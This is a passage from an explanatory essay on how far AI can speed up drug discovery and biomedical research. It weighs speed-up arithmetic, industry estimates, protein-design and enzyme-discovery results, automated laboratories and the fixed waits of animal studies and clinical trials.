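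The researchers also rated twelve possible limits on acceleration. They disagreed about biological and physical time limits, which three called crucial and one called insignificant, probably because their projects differed. One project required drawing blood from 200 people, and another required measuring an effect three months after an intervention. The scientific community's capacity to absorb what AI produces was the only limit that all eight researchers rated as at least moderate.

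The study's abstract and MedUni Vienna's summary, *Potential and limitations of AI in biomedical research* (2026), both describe this as a difficulty in absorbing new tools. The questionnaire instead asked how fast human scientists can absorb, verify and build on a much larger volume of findings. Training and funding can help people adopt a tool. A larger volume of findings slows research only where people have to understand each result before anyone acts on it, and AI could do some of that reading and checking.

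Hebenstreit and colleagues acknowledge that eight people are too few for firm conclusions, and one of the eight expects "to be wrong about most of" these predictions.

### From a laboratory project to a drug

The same formula applies to drug development. Suppose a drug needs 5 years of research before trials and 7.5 years in trials, or 12.5 years in all. These round numbers are illustrative and leave out regulatory review.

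| | Before trials | In trials | Total | Speed-up factor | Three attempts in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 5 years | 7.5 years | 12.5 years | 1 | 37.5 years |
| First part 25x faster | 0.2 years | 7.5 years | 7.7 years | 1.6 | 23.1 years |
| First part 25x faster, trials cut to one year | 0.2 years | 1 year | 1.2 years | 10.4 | 3.6 years |

Speeding up the first part 25-fold saves almost five years but makes the whole process only 1.6 times faster. Also shortening the trials to one year, which Amodei thinks is possible for drugs that work very well, would make it about 10 times faster.

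The last column matters for curing a disease because the first drug usually fails. If researchers need the result of each attempt to plan the next, three attempts take 23 years with long trials and under four with short ones. A forecaster who expects a cure within a decade of superintelligent AI can therefore allow for several failures if trials are short, but none if they are long. The example exaggerates the delay somewhat, since many drugs fail before the end of their trials and companies often test several at once. However, testing several at once helps only if at least one of them is already based on the right idea.

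Treating all five early years as compressible is also generous, because they include animal experiments. If one of those years is fixed, the speed-up factor with 7.5-year trials falls only slightly, from 1.6 to 1.4. With one-year trials, the fixed year makes up about half of the total time, so the factor falls from 10.4 to 5.8 and three attempts take six and a half years.

### Estimates from the drug industry

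Estimates from the industry and its analysts are much lower than tenfold. According to the *Faster, Please!* newsletter article *Must AI cure cancer?*, Goldman Sachs estimates that AI could cut the time to market by 20 to 25 percent, or about three years. Roughly half of the saving would come from the discovery phase, and the article attributes the gains in trials to faster patient recruitment and data analysis.

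Taking 1.5 years off each part of the example drug's development leaves 9.5 years, a speed-up factor of 1.3. This estimate assumes that candidates still go through the same phases and that doctors still follow patients for as long as before. It also assumes AI much like today's, which Amodei's forecast does not.

In this example, better discovery alone could save at most 40 percent of the time, because the drug would still need 7.5 years even if everything before trials took no time. Anyone who forecasts a larger saving for such a drug must also expect shorter trials.

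Many of the figures companies give describe a single stage. In Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a Reuters report, large companies say AI has cut the time to produce new molecules and move them into trials by as much as half. Novartis now takes 18 months to two years, instead of three years, to get from the start of a project to a drug candidate. For the 12.5-year drug, that saves 8 to 12 percent of the total. A research head at Sanofi expects AI to shorten early discovery by 20 to 25 percent within two years. Goldman Sachs's figure is the same percentage of a much longer period.

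Not every organisation gains from using AI at a single stage. In a survey by the consultancy Capgemini (2026), 43 percent of biopharma organisations used AI to find drug targets. Only about a third of those reported higher productivity, with an average time saving of 28 percent. If finding a target takes a year, that saves a little over three months.

Roland reports that total development times have grown longer again and now match the longest of the past decade. This is weak evidence against AI's ability to speed up development, because drugs that finish their trials now left the discovery stage years ago, before companies had today's tools. Waqas Haque, a cancer doctor on a team that counted 129 AI-enabled candidates in March 2026, expects many more to reach trials in the next few years, but told Reuters that they would probably not win approval any faster because of bottlenecks in human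 trials and at regulators.

### Removing steps and needing fewer attempts

The formula takes the list of steps as given. Hebenstreit and colleagues deliberately left out two ways AI could change the list: replacing experiments with simulations, and choosing experiments so well that researchers need fewer of them.

Removing a step can raise the total speed-up above the limit set by steps that take a fixed time. Sanofi says it saved at least a year on lunsekimig, an asthma drug, because AI-based analysis of early biological data allowed it to skip a dose-finding study. For the example drug, speeding up everything before trials 25-fold reduces the total to 7.7 years. Also dropping a year-long study from the trials reduces it to 6.7 years and raises the speed-up factor to 1.9, which is higher than any acceleration of the early work alone could achieve.

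In the 36-month project, a simulation that replaced 2 of the 3 fixed months would raise the total speed-up from 10-fold to more than 22-fold. It is uncertain how often this will be possible. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* argues that neither simulated molecules nor cells in a dish can yet show how several organs work together, so researchers still need live animals. The article quotes Martin Borch Jensen, founder of Gordian Biotechnology, who expects AI to get stuck on questions that require "data that we can't scale".

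Needing fewer attempts helps in a different way, because every attempt that researchers avoid takes its fixed time with it. For attempts made one after another, the formula becomes:

total time = number of attempts × (compressible time ÷ acceleration factor + fixed time)

Novo Nordisk says that it used to need about eight rounds of designing, making and testing a new molecule, at eight weeks each, and now needs three rounds of four weeks. That cuts the total from about 64 weeks to 12, a factor of about 5.3. Shorter rounds account for a factor of 2 and fewer rounds for a factor of about 2.7, so better choices saved more time than faster work did.

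The same reasoning applies to developing a whole drug. If the first two candidates fail and the third works, finding the third takes 37.5 years without AI. If AI picks it first and makes the early work 25 times faster, finding it takes 7.7 years, which is nearly five times faster even though trials take as long as they do today.

Working on the wrong thing can waste as much time as working slowly. One of the eight researchers in Hebenstreit and colleagues' survey had spent 12 months of a project optimising the wrong thing, and doubted that an AI with human-level judgement would have avoided this, however fast it was. Superintelligent AI should do better, unless running the experiment is the only way to discover the mistake.

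It is unclear whether today's AI already picks better drugs. Goldman Sachs puts the overall success rate of about 100 AI-developed candidates at roughly 10 percent, against 6 percent historically. At those rates, an approval takes 10 candidates on average instead of about 17. However, *How AI is supercharging drug development* (Axios, July 2026) reported that no AI-discovered drug had yet won FDA approval, so the 10 percent figure must depend heavily on projections from earlier phases. Roland's figure of 75 percent success for AI-enabled programmes at small companies covers only phase 1. Sceptics cited by Axios think the failure rate could stay around 90 percent, because designers may not account enough for how people's bodies respond and how much they differ.

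The formula also treats each step as starting only after the previous one ends, but steps in real projects overlap. If a scientist drafts a paper while the last cells are growing, drafting it faster saves no time. Hebenstreit and colleagues assume such overlaps roughly cancel out the idle periods their formula also leaves out.

Running projects in parallel matters more for the amount of progress than for the speed of any one project. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on AI-assisted work, discusses Amdahl's law alongside Gustafson's law, a 1988 counterargument that extra capacity can be used to solve more problems in the same time instead of solving one problem faster. A company whose chemists finish in half the time can send twice as many drugs into trials. But if hospitals can't run the additional trials, the new drugs will have to wait, and the time per drug will go up.

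## Finding drug targets and designing molecules

Before testing a new drug's safety in animals, researchers choose a target, look for molecules that act on it, improve the best ones and pick a single candidate. Companies report some of their largest time savings from AI in these steps. Respondents to a survey of 80 industry leaders and insiders, covered by Axios, estimated that AI had cut the time and cost of preclinical work by as much as 70 percent. For a drug that takes 12.5 years, five of them before trials, a 70 percent cut would reduce those five years to one and a half and the total to nine. However, 70 percent is the top of the range, and it is based on respondents' estimates rather than project records.

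### The steps before safety tests

A 2010 model of drug development by Steven Paul and colleagues gives typical times for these steps, starting after a company has chosen its target.

| Step | Typical time | What AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | not included | Searches papers and genetic data, ranks proteins by their likely role in the disease |
| Finding hits | 1 year | Predicts which compounds will bind to the target, or designs new ones |
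| Turning hits into leads | 1.5 years | Suggests changes that make the molecule bind more strongly and selectively |
| Improving the lead and selecting a candidate | 2 years | Predicts solubility, toxicity and how long the drug stays in the body |

Researchers who choose a drug target are predicting that changing one protein will change the disease. The evidence is scattered over thousands of papers and datasets, so language models are well suited to gathering it. OpenAI tuned its model GPT-Rosalind for this kind of work, including literature research, forming hypotheses and planning experiments. According to The Decoder, it outperforms earlier GPT models in OpenAI's own evaluations. That comparison doesn't show whether GPT-Rosalind chooses better targets than a team of biologists.

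Companies traditionally had robots test hundreds of thousands of compounds to find ones that act on the target. AI can do much of this screening on a computer if the shape of the target protein is known. Chemists then make the most promising molecules and test them in the laboratory.

Improving a molecule takes longer because its properties conflict. A change that makes it bind more strongly may also make it insoluble or toxic to the liver. Chemists therefore go through repeated rounds of designing, making and testing. AI reduces the number of rounds by predicting several properties at once. Novo Nordisk reportedly used it to go from eight rounds to three. Choosing the final candidate still depends on measurements in cells and animals, because a wrong prediction at this point can waste years.

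### Insilico's drug for lung fibrosis

The best-known drug to have gone through all these steps with AI is rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Insilico's software picked the target, an enzyme called TNIK, and a generative model designed molecules to block it. The company went from looking for a target to naming a preclinical candidate in about 18 months, which accounts of the project often compare with a typical five to six years.

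The baseline of five and a half years from Paul and colleagues' model is too long for this comparison because it includes a year of preclinical safety tests, which Insilico's 18 months for rentosertib leave out. Without that year, the model gives four and a half years to choose a candidate, so Insilico was about three times faster. Insilico Medicine's *AI Meets IPF* gives a shorter industry average of 2.5 to 4 years from the start of a project to a candidate, and an average of 13 months for the company's own projects. Against that industry average, rentosertib was 1.7 to 2.7 times faster.

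Even this comparison is inexact, because nobody ran the same project without AI. Insilico's 18 months include the search for a target, which Paul and colleagues leave out, so the true advantage could be larger. But cancer researchers had already studied TNIK and published molecules that block it, which gave chemists a better start than an unexplored protein would have.

*A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2025) reports the first trial of the drug in patients with the disease. The trial randomly assigned 71 people at 22 sites in China to 12 weeks of a placebo or one of three doses. Neither patients nor doctors knew who was receiving the drug or at what dose. The trial mainly tested safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. According to BiopharmaTrend,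 it rose by an average of 98.4 millilitres in the group on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 millilitres in the placebo group.

The 71 patients were split into four groups of only about 18 each. AJMC gives a 95 percent confidence interval for the placebo group that runs from a loss of 116 millilitres to a gain of 76. If the result for the highest dose was about as uncertain, the interval for its difference from placebo would run from roughly −17 to +254 millilitres, which includes zero. The data on quality of life were mostly inconclusive. Drug Discovery and Development reports that serious side effects were about equally rare in all groups, and that liver toxicity and diarrhoea were the most common reasons for stopping treatment.

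A placebo is the right comparison for testing whether rentosertib works, and the result is promising enough to justify a larger trial. The trial can't show whether AI chose a better target than people would have, because it didn't include a second drug with a human-chosen target. Xu and colleagues call for longer trials in more varied patients. After the results came out in June 2025, Insilico was talking to regulators about larger trials in China and the United States, according to Particle News. The drug was still unapproved in mid-2026.

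Insilico announced the candidate in February 2021. It then took more than four years to reach published results from a 12-week trial, almost three times as long as finding the target and designing the molecule.

### Proteins designed by a general-purpose model

Many newer drugs are proteins, such as antibodies, and designing them used to require specialised software. OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November 2026, describes tests of whether a general-purpose language model can design proteins. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed minibinders, very small proteins that attach to a chosen spot on a target. It worked out their three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and helped choose which designs to test, and the protein company Onava made and tested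 the chosen designs.

Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says GPT-6 Can Design Proteins* that 35 of 322 designs against five human proteins, or 10.9 percent, showed evidence of binding. The hits were spread unevenly, with 18 for the immune protein IL-17A but only one for TrkA, a protein involved in pain, according to a Japanese summary, oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

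*OpenAI发布GPT-6蛋白质设计预印本* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, compares the 10.9 percent with 19 percent for RFdiffusion, a specialised design tool. The 19 percent comes from RFdiffusion's original 2023 paper, which tested a partly different set of targets in another laboratory. A fair test would give both tools the same targets and measure binding in the same way. It would also include newer specialised tools, some of which have higher reported rates than RFdiffusion. The experiment therefore shows that a general-purpose model can do a large part of the work, but not that it does so better than specialised tools. It also provides little evidence about time savings, because specialised tools were already fast.

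In a second experiment, GPT-6 models wrote new sequences for parts of existing antibodies. Of 182 redesigned sequences for six nanobodies (small antibody fragments), 128 (70 percent) bound to the target. For five therapeutic antibodies, 179 of 272 redesigned fragments (66 percent) still bound. These rates are much higher than for the minibinders, but the models started from antibodies that already worked.

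OpenAI also ran computer-based comparisons that gave all the tools the same problems. On a test of building a protein around a fixed structural feature, OpenAI's strongest internal model succeeded with 43.7 percent of its designs and RFdiffusion with 27.8 percent. GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion. On predicting how a small molecule sits in a protein, GPT-6.2 scored 93 percent and the specialised tool DiffDock-L scored 50 percent. The baselines are fairer than in the laboratory experiment, but the designs' success was measured only by computer. The models may also have memorised some of the answers during training, as oaoage notes.

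Designing proteins now takes little human effort. In Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026), an internal research model designed proteins from one prompt and four follow-ups, and two companies then tested 211 of the designs in the laboratory. Before a protein that binds can become a drug, researchers still have to find out whether it binds to anything else, is stable, has the intended effect on cells and is safe.

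### What AlphaFold changed

AlphaFold provides the longest record of what happens after AI removes a bottleneck early in research. Working out one protein's structure by experiment can take months or years and cost about $100,000. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released predicted structures for hundreds of thousands of proteins, and later for more than 200 million. Kellogg Insight puts the total at 1,500 times the number laboratories had worked out in decades.

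The economists Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, measured how AlphaFold affected later research. They used a database of about 570,000 well-studied proteins, of which only 8 percent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Those 8 percent serve as the control group because AlphaFold added little new information about them. The other proteins gained a predicted structure. If a lack of structures had been holding research back, work on these proteins should have grown faster than work on the control group after 2021.

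Basic research on the proteins without an earlier structure rose by 15 to 40 percent relative to the control group, depending on the estimate. New papers on these proteins were also much more likely to cite AlphaFold, which suggests that its structures caused the change. Because the figure is relative, part of the rise could come from biologists moving from well-known proteins to neglected ones, in which case total research would have grown by less.

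Hill and Stein then looked at early drug research, using a public database of experiments that test whether small molecules bind to a protein. They found no increase in experiments on proteins with newly predicted structures in the three years after AlphaFold's release. The results are noisy, and drug companies keep many such experiments secret, so Hill and Stein could have missed a modest increase. A structure shows where a drug could attach, but not whether attaching there would help a patient. Hill and Stein think that biologists need to learn more about what these proteins do before anyone can use them as drug targets.

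Biologists continued to publish experimental structures at almost the same rate after AlphaFold became available, and used its predictions as starting points for interpreting their data. Hill and Stein caution that this may partly be because established scientists prefer to keep doing what they were trained to do.

An analysis of 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and protein structures by the Innovation Growth Lab (2025) gives a more favourable picture. According to Google DeepMind's (2025) summary, researchers who used AlphaFold submitted over 40 percent more new experimental structures. Work linked to AlphaFold was also twice as likely as typical structural biology to be cited in clinical articles, and more likely to be cited in patents. But the analysis measures association, so AlphaFold may not have caused these differences. The most productive laboratories may have been the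 first to adopt it, and scientists may have used it most on proteins that already interested drug companies. Hill and Stein's comparison handles this problem better because it depends on which proteins lacked a structure, not on who chose to use AlphaFold. They did not study patents, so the evidence that AlphaFold led to more patents is weaker than the evidence that it led to more basic research.

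The same caution applies to newer and larger collections. In May 2026, Biohub, a research institute funded by Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan, released a map of 6.8 billion proteins with 1.1 billion predicted structures. In Axios' *Zuckerberg's Biohub unveils AI "world model" of proteins* (2026), the institute says its system can do years of protein research in hours or days. That may be true of predicting structures, but after AlphaFold, a 1,500-fold increase in structures brought at most a 40 percent relative increase in basic research and no measurable increase in early drug research within three years.

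### A new enzyme system with no known use

Amodei's forecast depends less on faster drug design than on more frequent major discoveries, such as CRISPR. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running its Claude models had found a previously unknown enzyme system that resembles CRISPR. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe the search in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*. Reverse transcriptases are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and some are useful laboratory tools. The researchers asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of related proteins for new systems containing these enzymes.

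Constantin (2026) reported in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions. One agent planned and carried out each task, and another reviewed it. They collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes and sent 19 reports to the human scientists. The most interesting find came from a side investigation, when an agent reading raw DNA from a virus that infects bacteria noticed a repeating pattern next to an unusual enzyme. Before reporting the pattern, the agent counted the copies and checked known systems and published papers for anything similar. Conventional software could easily have missed the pattern because it usually searches for features specified in advance.

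The system, ART, consists of an enzyme, a partner gene and a row of 3 to 21 repeats. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the virus turns the repeats into a set of distinct short RNAs, like those that guide the cutting of DNA in CRISPR. ART is worth studying because the few known systems with the same combination of features can all cut, copy or paste DNA. But the researchers have not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Nobody knows what ART does, so it is not yet a gene-editing tool, and *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System* (Bassi, 2026) describes its potential usefulness as unclear. *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (Hunt, 2026) reports that the announcement also led to controversy.

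No human team has carried out the same search, so there is no direct baseline for the 21.5 hours. CRISPR provides a rough one, since biologists took from the 1980s to 2012 to get from its odd repeats to a programmable cutting tool. Research on ART is only slightly past the start of that process. If AI can find many such systems in a day, the early stage will become enormously faster, but most of the systems may have no use in medicine. The discovery is good evidence that AI can notice something that looks important without being told what to look for. How quickly researchers can work out what ART does will be a better test of Amodei's forecast.

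### The record in clinical trials

Counts of AI-discovered drugs differ mainly because researchers define the term differently. Haque's team counted "AI-enabled" candidates, which can include drugs for which AI did only part of the work. The best-known count of results by trial phase, published by Jayatunga and colleagues in 2024, covered drugs from companies built around AI, including some existing drugs that AI had matched to a new disease.

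In that count, 21 of 24 drugs (88 percent) succeeded in phase 1, well above the industry average. In phase 2, 4 of 10 (40 percent) succeeded, which is about average. With only ten drugs, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 12 to 74 percent, so the true phase 2 rate could be much worse than average or twice as good. Roland's more recent phase 1 figure, 75 percent for AI-enabled programmes at small companies, is lower but comes from a different group of drugs.

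A high success rate in phase 1 is plausible because phase 1 mainly tests safety and how the body handles a drug, which AI can learn to predict from data on thousands of earlier molecules. The rate may still overstate AI's ability somewhat, since a drug that AI matches to a new disease has often already passed safety tests. Phase 2 is the first serious test of whether acting on the target helps patients, and there is no clear sign yet that AI improves the success rate there.

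A review in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery* similarly calls the clinical impact of AI "disappointingly limited", according to *AI is not yet driving drug development* (Primack and Rychlewski, 2026). Investors have put more than $40 billion into AI drug companies this decade, but very few of the resulting drugs have moved beyond phase 2. This is partly because the companies are young. One founded in 2021 would be unlikely to have a drug in phase 3 by now, even if it had chosen well.

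No AI-discovered drug had been approved by July 2026, and which one counts as the first will depend on the definition of "AI-discovered". Zasocitinib, a psoriasis drug that the company Nimbus designed with software from Schrödinger, succeeded in phase 3 trials in 2025, and its owner Takeda planned to apply for approval. A strict definition would exclude it, because the software relied heavily on simulating physics and scientists already knew the target. Moderna and Merck have announced that a phase 3 trial of their personalised cancer treatment met its endpoints. AI selects the mutations to attack in each patient's tumour, but people came up with the treatment itself. Approval of either drug would not be evidence that AI can find new targets.

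### Why the target matters more than the speed of design

If the target has little to do with the disease, even a well-designed molecule will fail. The company usually learns this in phase 2, after paying for the design, the animal tests and the first trials. David Shaywitz, who co-wrote the review, explains in *AI in Drug R&D* (Timmerman Report, 2026) that the team modelled equal improvements in speed, cost and success rate at each stage of development. In the model, higher success rates in clinical trials, especially around phase 2, helped most.

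Suppose a drug needs five years of work before trials, four years in phases 1 and 2, and three and a half years in phase 3. Suppose also that a company tries two wrong targets, each of which fails at the end of phase 2, before it finds the right one.

| | Time for each failure | Time for the success | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 9 years | 12.5 years | 30.5 years |
| Work before trials 70 percent faster | 5.5 years | 9 years | 20 years |
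| Normal speed, right target first | none | 12.5 years | 12.5 years |
| 70 percent faster, right target first | none | 9 years | 9 years |

Choosing the right target saves 18 years here, while faster design saves 10.5. The example assumes that the company tries one target at a time and that every failure is due to the target. In practice, companies compete on several targets at once, and some drugs fail because of side effects or a badly chosen dose. Faster design also makes it cheaper to try more targets, though a drug for each one still has to go through phase 2.

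Much AI work nevertheless concentrates on finding molecules. Shaywitz compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight. AI learns well when it has plenty of relevant data, a clear goal and quick, reliable feedback. Chemists can measure within days whether a molecule binds, but it takes years to find out whether a target matters in patients, and each trial adds only one answer. Data already limit biological models in general, according to Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026).

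Superintelligent AI might need fewer such answers, because it could combine evidence from genetics, animal studies and failed trials better than people do. Better choices of target may be possible, since Minikel and colleagues found in 2024 that drugs were 2.6 times as likely to succeed in the clinic if human genetic evidence linked their target to the disease. Companies can already use that evidence without advanced AI, so an AI system would have to do better than simply preferring genetically supported targets.

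The most direct proof would be a higher success rate in phase 2 for targets that AI chose. The comparison should use human-chosen targets from the same years and for similar diseases, and it should separate new targets from familiar ones. Otherwise a company could raise its success rate by choosing safe targets that others have already tested. The comparison would also need far more drugs than the ten in Jayatunga and colleagues' count. Researchers would need about 40 drugs in each group to reliably detect a rise in phase 2 success from 30 to 60 percent, and about 160 in each group to detect a rise from 30 to 45 percent.

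Forecasting could provide an answer sooner. Researchers could ask an AI system to predict the results of several hundred phase 2 trials already under way, publish the predictions, and compare their accuracy with that of experts and the genetic rule as the results come in. Testing the system on old trials would be faster still, but a language model may have read how those trials ended. The forecasts would show whether AI can recognise a bad target before patients take the drug, which companies now manage only part of the time. Even accurate forecasts would not prove that AI can find entirely new targets, because people chose the ones in these trials.

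## Laboratory and animal experiments

In the cell and animal tests that come before human trials, much of the time goes on work such as preparing samples, running machines and writing reports, which AI and robots could do faster. The rest is waiting for something to grow or for an effect to appear. For common methods the waits are roughly these:

| Wait | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Growing enough human cells from a frozen sample | 1 to 3 weeks |
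| Growing an organoid, a tiny piece of organ-like tissue made from stem cells | 1 to several months |
| Breeding a line of mice with a new genetic change | 7 to 12 months |
| Growing a transplanted tumour in a mouse | 2 to 4 weeks from a standard cell line, 2 to 6 months from a patient's tissue |
| Dosing animals before a short first trial in people | 2 to 4 weeks |
| Dosing animals before long-term use in patients | 6 months in rats, 9 months in dogs or monkeys |
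| Testing whether a drug causes cancer in rats | 2 years |

The mouse line takes so long because it usually requires three generations. A mouse pregnancy lasts about three weeks and the young can breed at about seven weeks, so each generation takes about ten weeks. Biologists edit the embryo and then usually breed two more generations to get animals with the change in both copies of the gene, which takes about 30 weeks in total. The number of generations depends on the method, although Hebenstreit and colleagues count the development of animal models as fixed time. When the editing works in nearly all of an embryo's cells, researchers can sometimes study the first generation directly, after about ten weeks.

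Much of the time that animal safety tests take is not fixed. In the model by Paul and colleagues, the tests take a year, but the animals receive the drug for only about a month, and researchers may watch some of them for another month to see whether they recover. Two species can be tested at the same time. The other ten months are spent making enough of the drug, waiting for a testing company to have room, examining tissue and writing reports.

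The longer safety studies normally run alongside early human trials, so they rarely cause delays today. They would start to cause delays if trials shrank to one year, as Amodei expects for very effective drugs. A nine-month study in dogs would take up most of that year, and a two-year study in rats would last longer than the trials.

### How an automated laboratory works

In an automated laboratory, AI chooses the experiments, robots carry them out and the results guide the next choice. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues describe connecting OpenAI's model GPT-5 to a robotic laboratory at the company Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper recipe for cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The test protein glows, so a machine can measure how much of it each recipe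 yields.

Each round went as follows:

1. GPT-5 designed plates with 384 small wells. A plate held 78 recipes, each in four copies, plus controls.
2. Software checked that the robots could carry out the design, for example that the volumes were allowed and the ingredients in stock.
3. Robots measured out the ingredients and moved the plates between machines on a track.
4. The plates incubated for about 20 hours, and an instrument measured the glow.
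5. GPT-5 analysed the results, wrote a notebook entry with new hypotheses and designed the next plates.

After six rounds, the best recipe made the protein for $422 per gram, compared with $698 for the best published recipe, and its yield was 27 percent higher. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 recipes tested in six months, or about 160 a day. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the total as more than 36,000.

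Besides loading the machines, staff had to change several stock solutions in the first round before the robots could dispense them accurately, and copies of the same recipe gave very different yields. Before the fourth round, staff also improved the DNA and the cell extract, and gave GPT-5 internet access and the paper describing the previous record. Results then improved sharply, but so much had changed at once that it is hard to say how much of the gain came from GPT-5. The $698 figure comes from another laboratory, so the comparison doesn't show what human scientists would have achieved with the same robots.

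The six 20-hour incubations took five days in total, about 3 percent of the project's six months. Most of the remaining time went on working through up to 146 plates a round, buying ingredients and fixing problems. Better organisation and more machines could shorten such a project a great deal before incubation time became the limit. Cell-free synthesis is an easy case, though, because it needs no growing cells and gives an answer within a day. OpenAI also cautions that the result covers one protein in one system.

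### More experiments at once or shorter ones

Hebenstreit and colleagues collected measured gains from other automated laboratories, and drew on some of them in assuming that future AI could speed up physical work 25-fold. One robotic system made a library of 20 compounds 1.7 times faster, in 72 hours instead of 120, with comparable quality.

A second system ran 688 chemistry experiments in eight days, 16 at a time. By hand, each would have taken an estimated half a day, or 344 days in all, so the system was about 40 times faster. Its 43 batches took about four and a half hours each, which is no faster than the half working day needed for one experiment by hand. The whole gain came from running 16 experiments at once and from working day and night, which triples the hours. A chemist who needed the result of one experiment before planning the next would have gained only from the longer hours.

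Some machines shorten individual experiments. An automated materials laboratory cut sintering, which fuses a powder by heating it, to ten minutes, down from two to six hours. Chemists and materials scientists can often speed up a reaction with more heat or pressure. Biologists have less room to do this because living cells die outside a narrow range of conditions.

Delays outside the experiment can also use up the time that AI saves. One team used AI and automated testing to engineer a protein in six months, a task that usually takes six to twelve. Shipping took up part of the six months. The team estimated that better planning would reduce the project to two months, and continuous operation to one or two weeks.

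The newest systems apply the same loop to more biological problems. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality*, from October 2026, reports that AI agents working with laboratory robots found proteins that bind very tightly to cancer targets. Researchers at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden built a robot scientist that studies baker's yeast. According to Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026), the robot identifies open questions, recommends experiments, evaluates the results and refines its knowledge. Yeast suits this work because it doubles in about 90 minutes, much faster than human cells. Both results are better evidence that AI can direct laboratory biology than that it shortens a drug project, since neither system had to wait for results from animal experiments.

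### What robots still can't do at the bench

Robots often stop when something unexpected happens. *Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) describes a visit to the A-Lab in Berkeley, which makes new materials at roughly 100 times the pace of a human researcher. When a rack jams or a sample spills at night, the work halts until a graduate student logs in and tries to fix it. The A-Lab has also had trouble verifying its results. In 2023 its scientists reported making dozens of new materials in days, but they later had to correct the paper after other researchers questioned whether the materials were new.

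Animal experiments are harder to automate than work with powders and plates. Jacob Kimmel, who heads the longevity company NewLimit, told the publication Transformer that no machine can yet reproduce the human hand. The article gives the examples of holding a wriggling mouse pup and sensing from slight resistance that an electrode is misplaced. According to the article, robots will probably need years or even decades to learn such work, however fast AI improves.

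A shortage of good robots would limit how many animal studies can run at once more than how long each one takes. Human technicians can already handle mice, and AI could direct them. Each study would take about as long with perfect robots as with people, because most of the time is spent waiting for the animals to grow or fall ill.

### The data problem

AlphaFold, the usual example of AI replacing slow experiments, had unusually good training data. The Protein Data Bank held decades of protein structures in a standard format. The task was well defined, and biologists had reliable ways to check an answer. Transformer points out that there is no "Cancer Data Bank". Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and the right treatment could be anything from a pill to living cells.

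Much of what researchers would need to know is also hard to measure. A biopsy shows a small part of a tumour at one moment. Biologists usually have to destroy a cell to read its contents, so they can't watch the same cell change. Old records are of limited help because many are in paper notebooks or obsolete formats, and researchers didn't record some of the variables that mattered.

Even where data are plentiful, early successes can mislead. The podcast hosts Dattani and Trefethen quote the biologist Claus Wilke, who recalls papers from 2003 to 2009 that made several problems in protein design seem solved. Researchers are still working on all of them. Dattani is more hopeful about rare diseases with a single genetic cause, provided somebody collects the data, because one mutation with a large effect is easier to find than hundreds with small effects.

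The hardest part of the problem is how long some experiments must run. Kimmel gives the example of measuring how long primates live, which he says nobody can scale "in any pragmatic way". Rhesus monkeys in captivity live for about 25 years. Two American studies of whether eating less extends their lives began in the late 1980s and took about two decades to report on survival, and their results conflicted. Superintelligent AI could have designed both studies better and perhaps foreseen the conflict, but it could not have made the monkeys age faster.

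Transformer argues that AI cannot simulate the course of a disease that nobody has fully recorded in a living body, because biology has no known equations like those that describe the atmosphere. The article is responding to the objection that billions of superintelligent AIs would need fewer measurements and would simulate the rest. It accepts that AI would choose better experiments and find more in existing data.

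The argument is strongest for outcomes that take decades and weaker for the course of disease in general. Researchers can sometimes work out how a disease progresses by examining thousands of patients at different stages in the same month, rather than following one patient for 20 years. But this doesn't show which of the early cases would have become serious. For that, they need people who gave samples long ago. Some collections of this kind exist, including the UK Biobank, which recruited half a million volunteers between 2006 and 2010 and has recorded their illnesses since. It lacks most of the tissue samples that would show what happened inside their organs, but AI could start learning from it without waiting another 20 years.

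### How AI could get around missing data

Better measurements would weaken the argument most directly. Measuring which genes are active in a cell usually destroys it, but a method called Live-seq, published in 2022, does so by drawing out a little fluid and leaves most cells alive. If superintelligent AI could extend such methods to tissue inside the body, a single animal could supply a series of measurements that now takes many animals. Researchers would still have to wait for results, but they would learn more from each month of waiting.

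AI can also predict the results of some measurements that nobody has made. AlphaGenome 2, a Google DeepMind model, takes a long stretch of DNA and a type of cell and predicts which genes are active there and how a mutation would change this. *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states* (Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues) reports that, at 90 percent precision, the model found twice as many of the mutations known to change gene activity as earlier models did at the same precision. The model learned from large collections of human and mouse cells, so it extends existing measurements rather than working from first principles.

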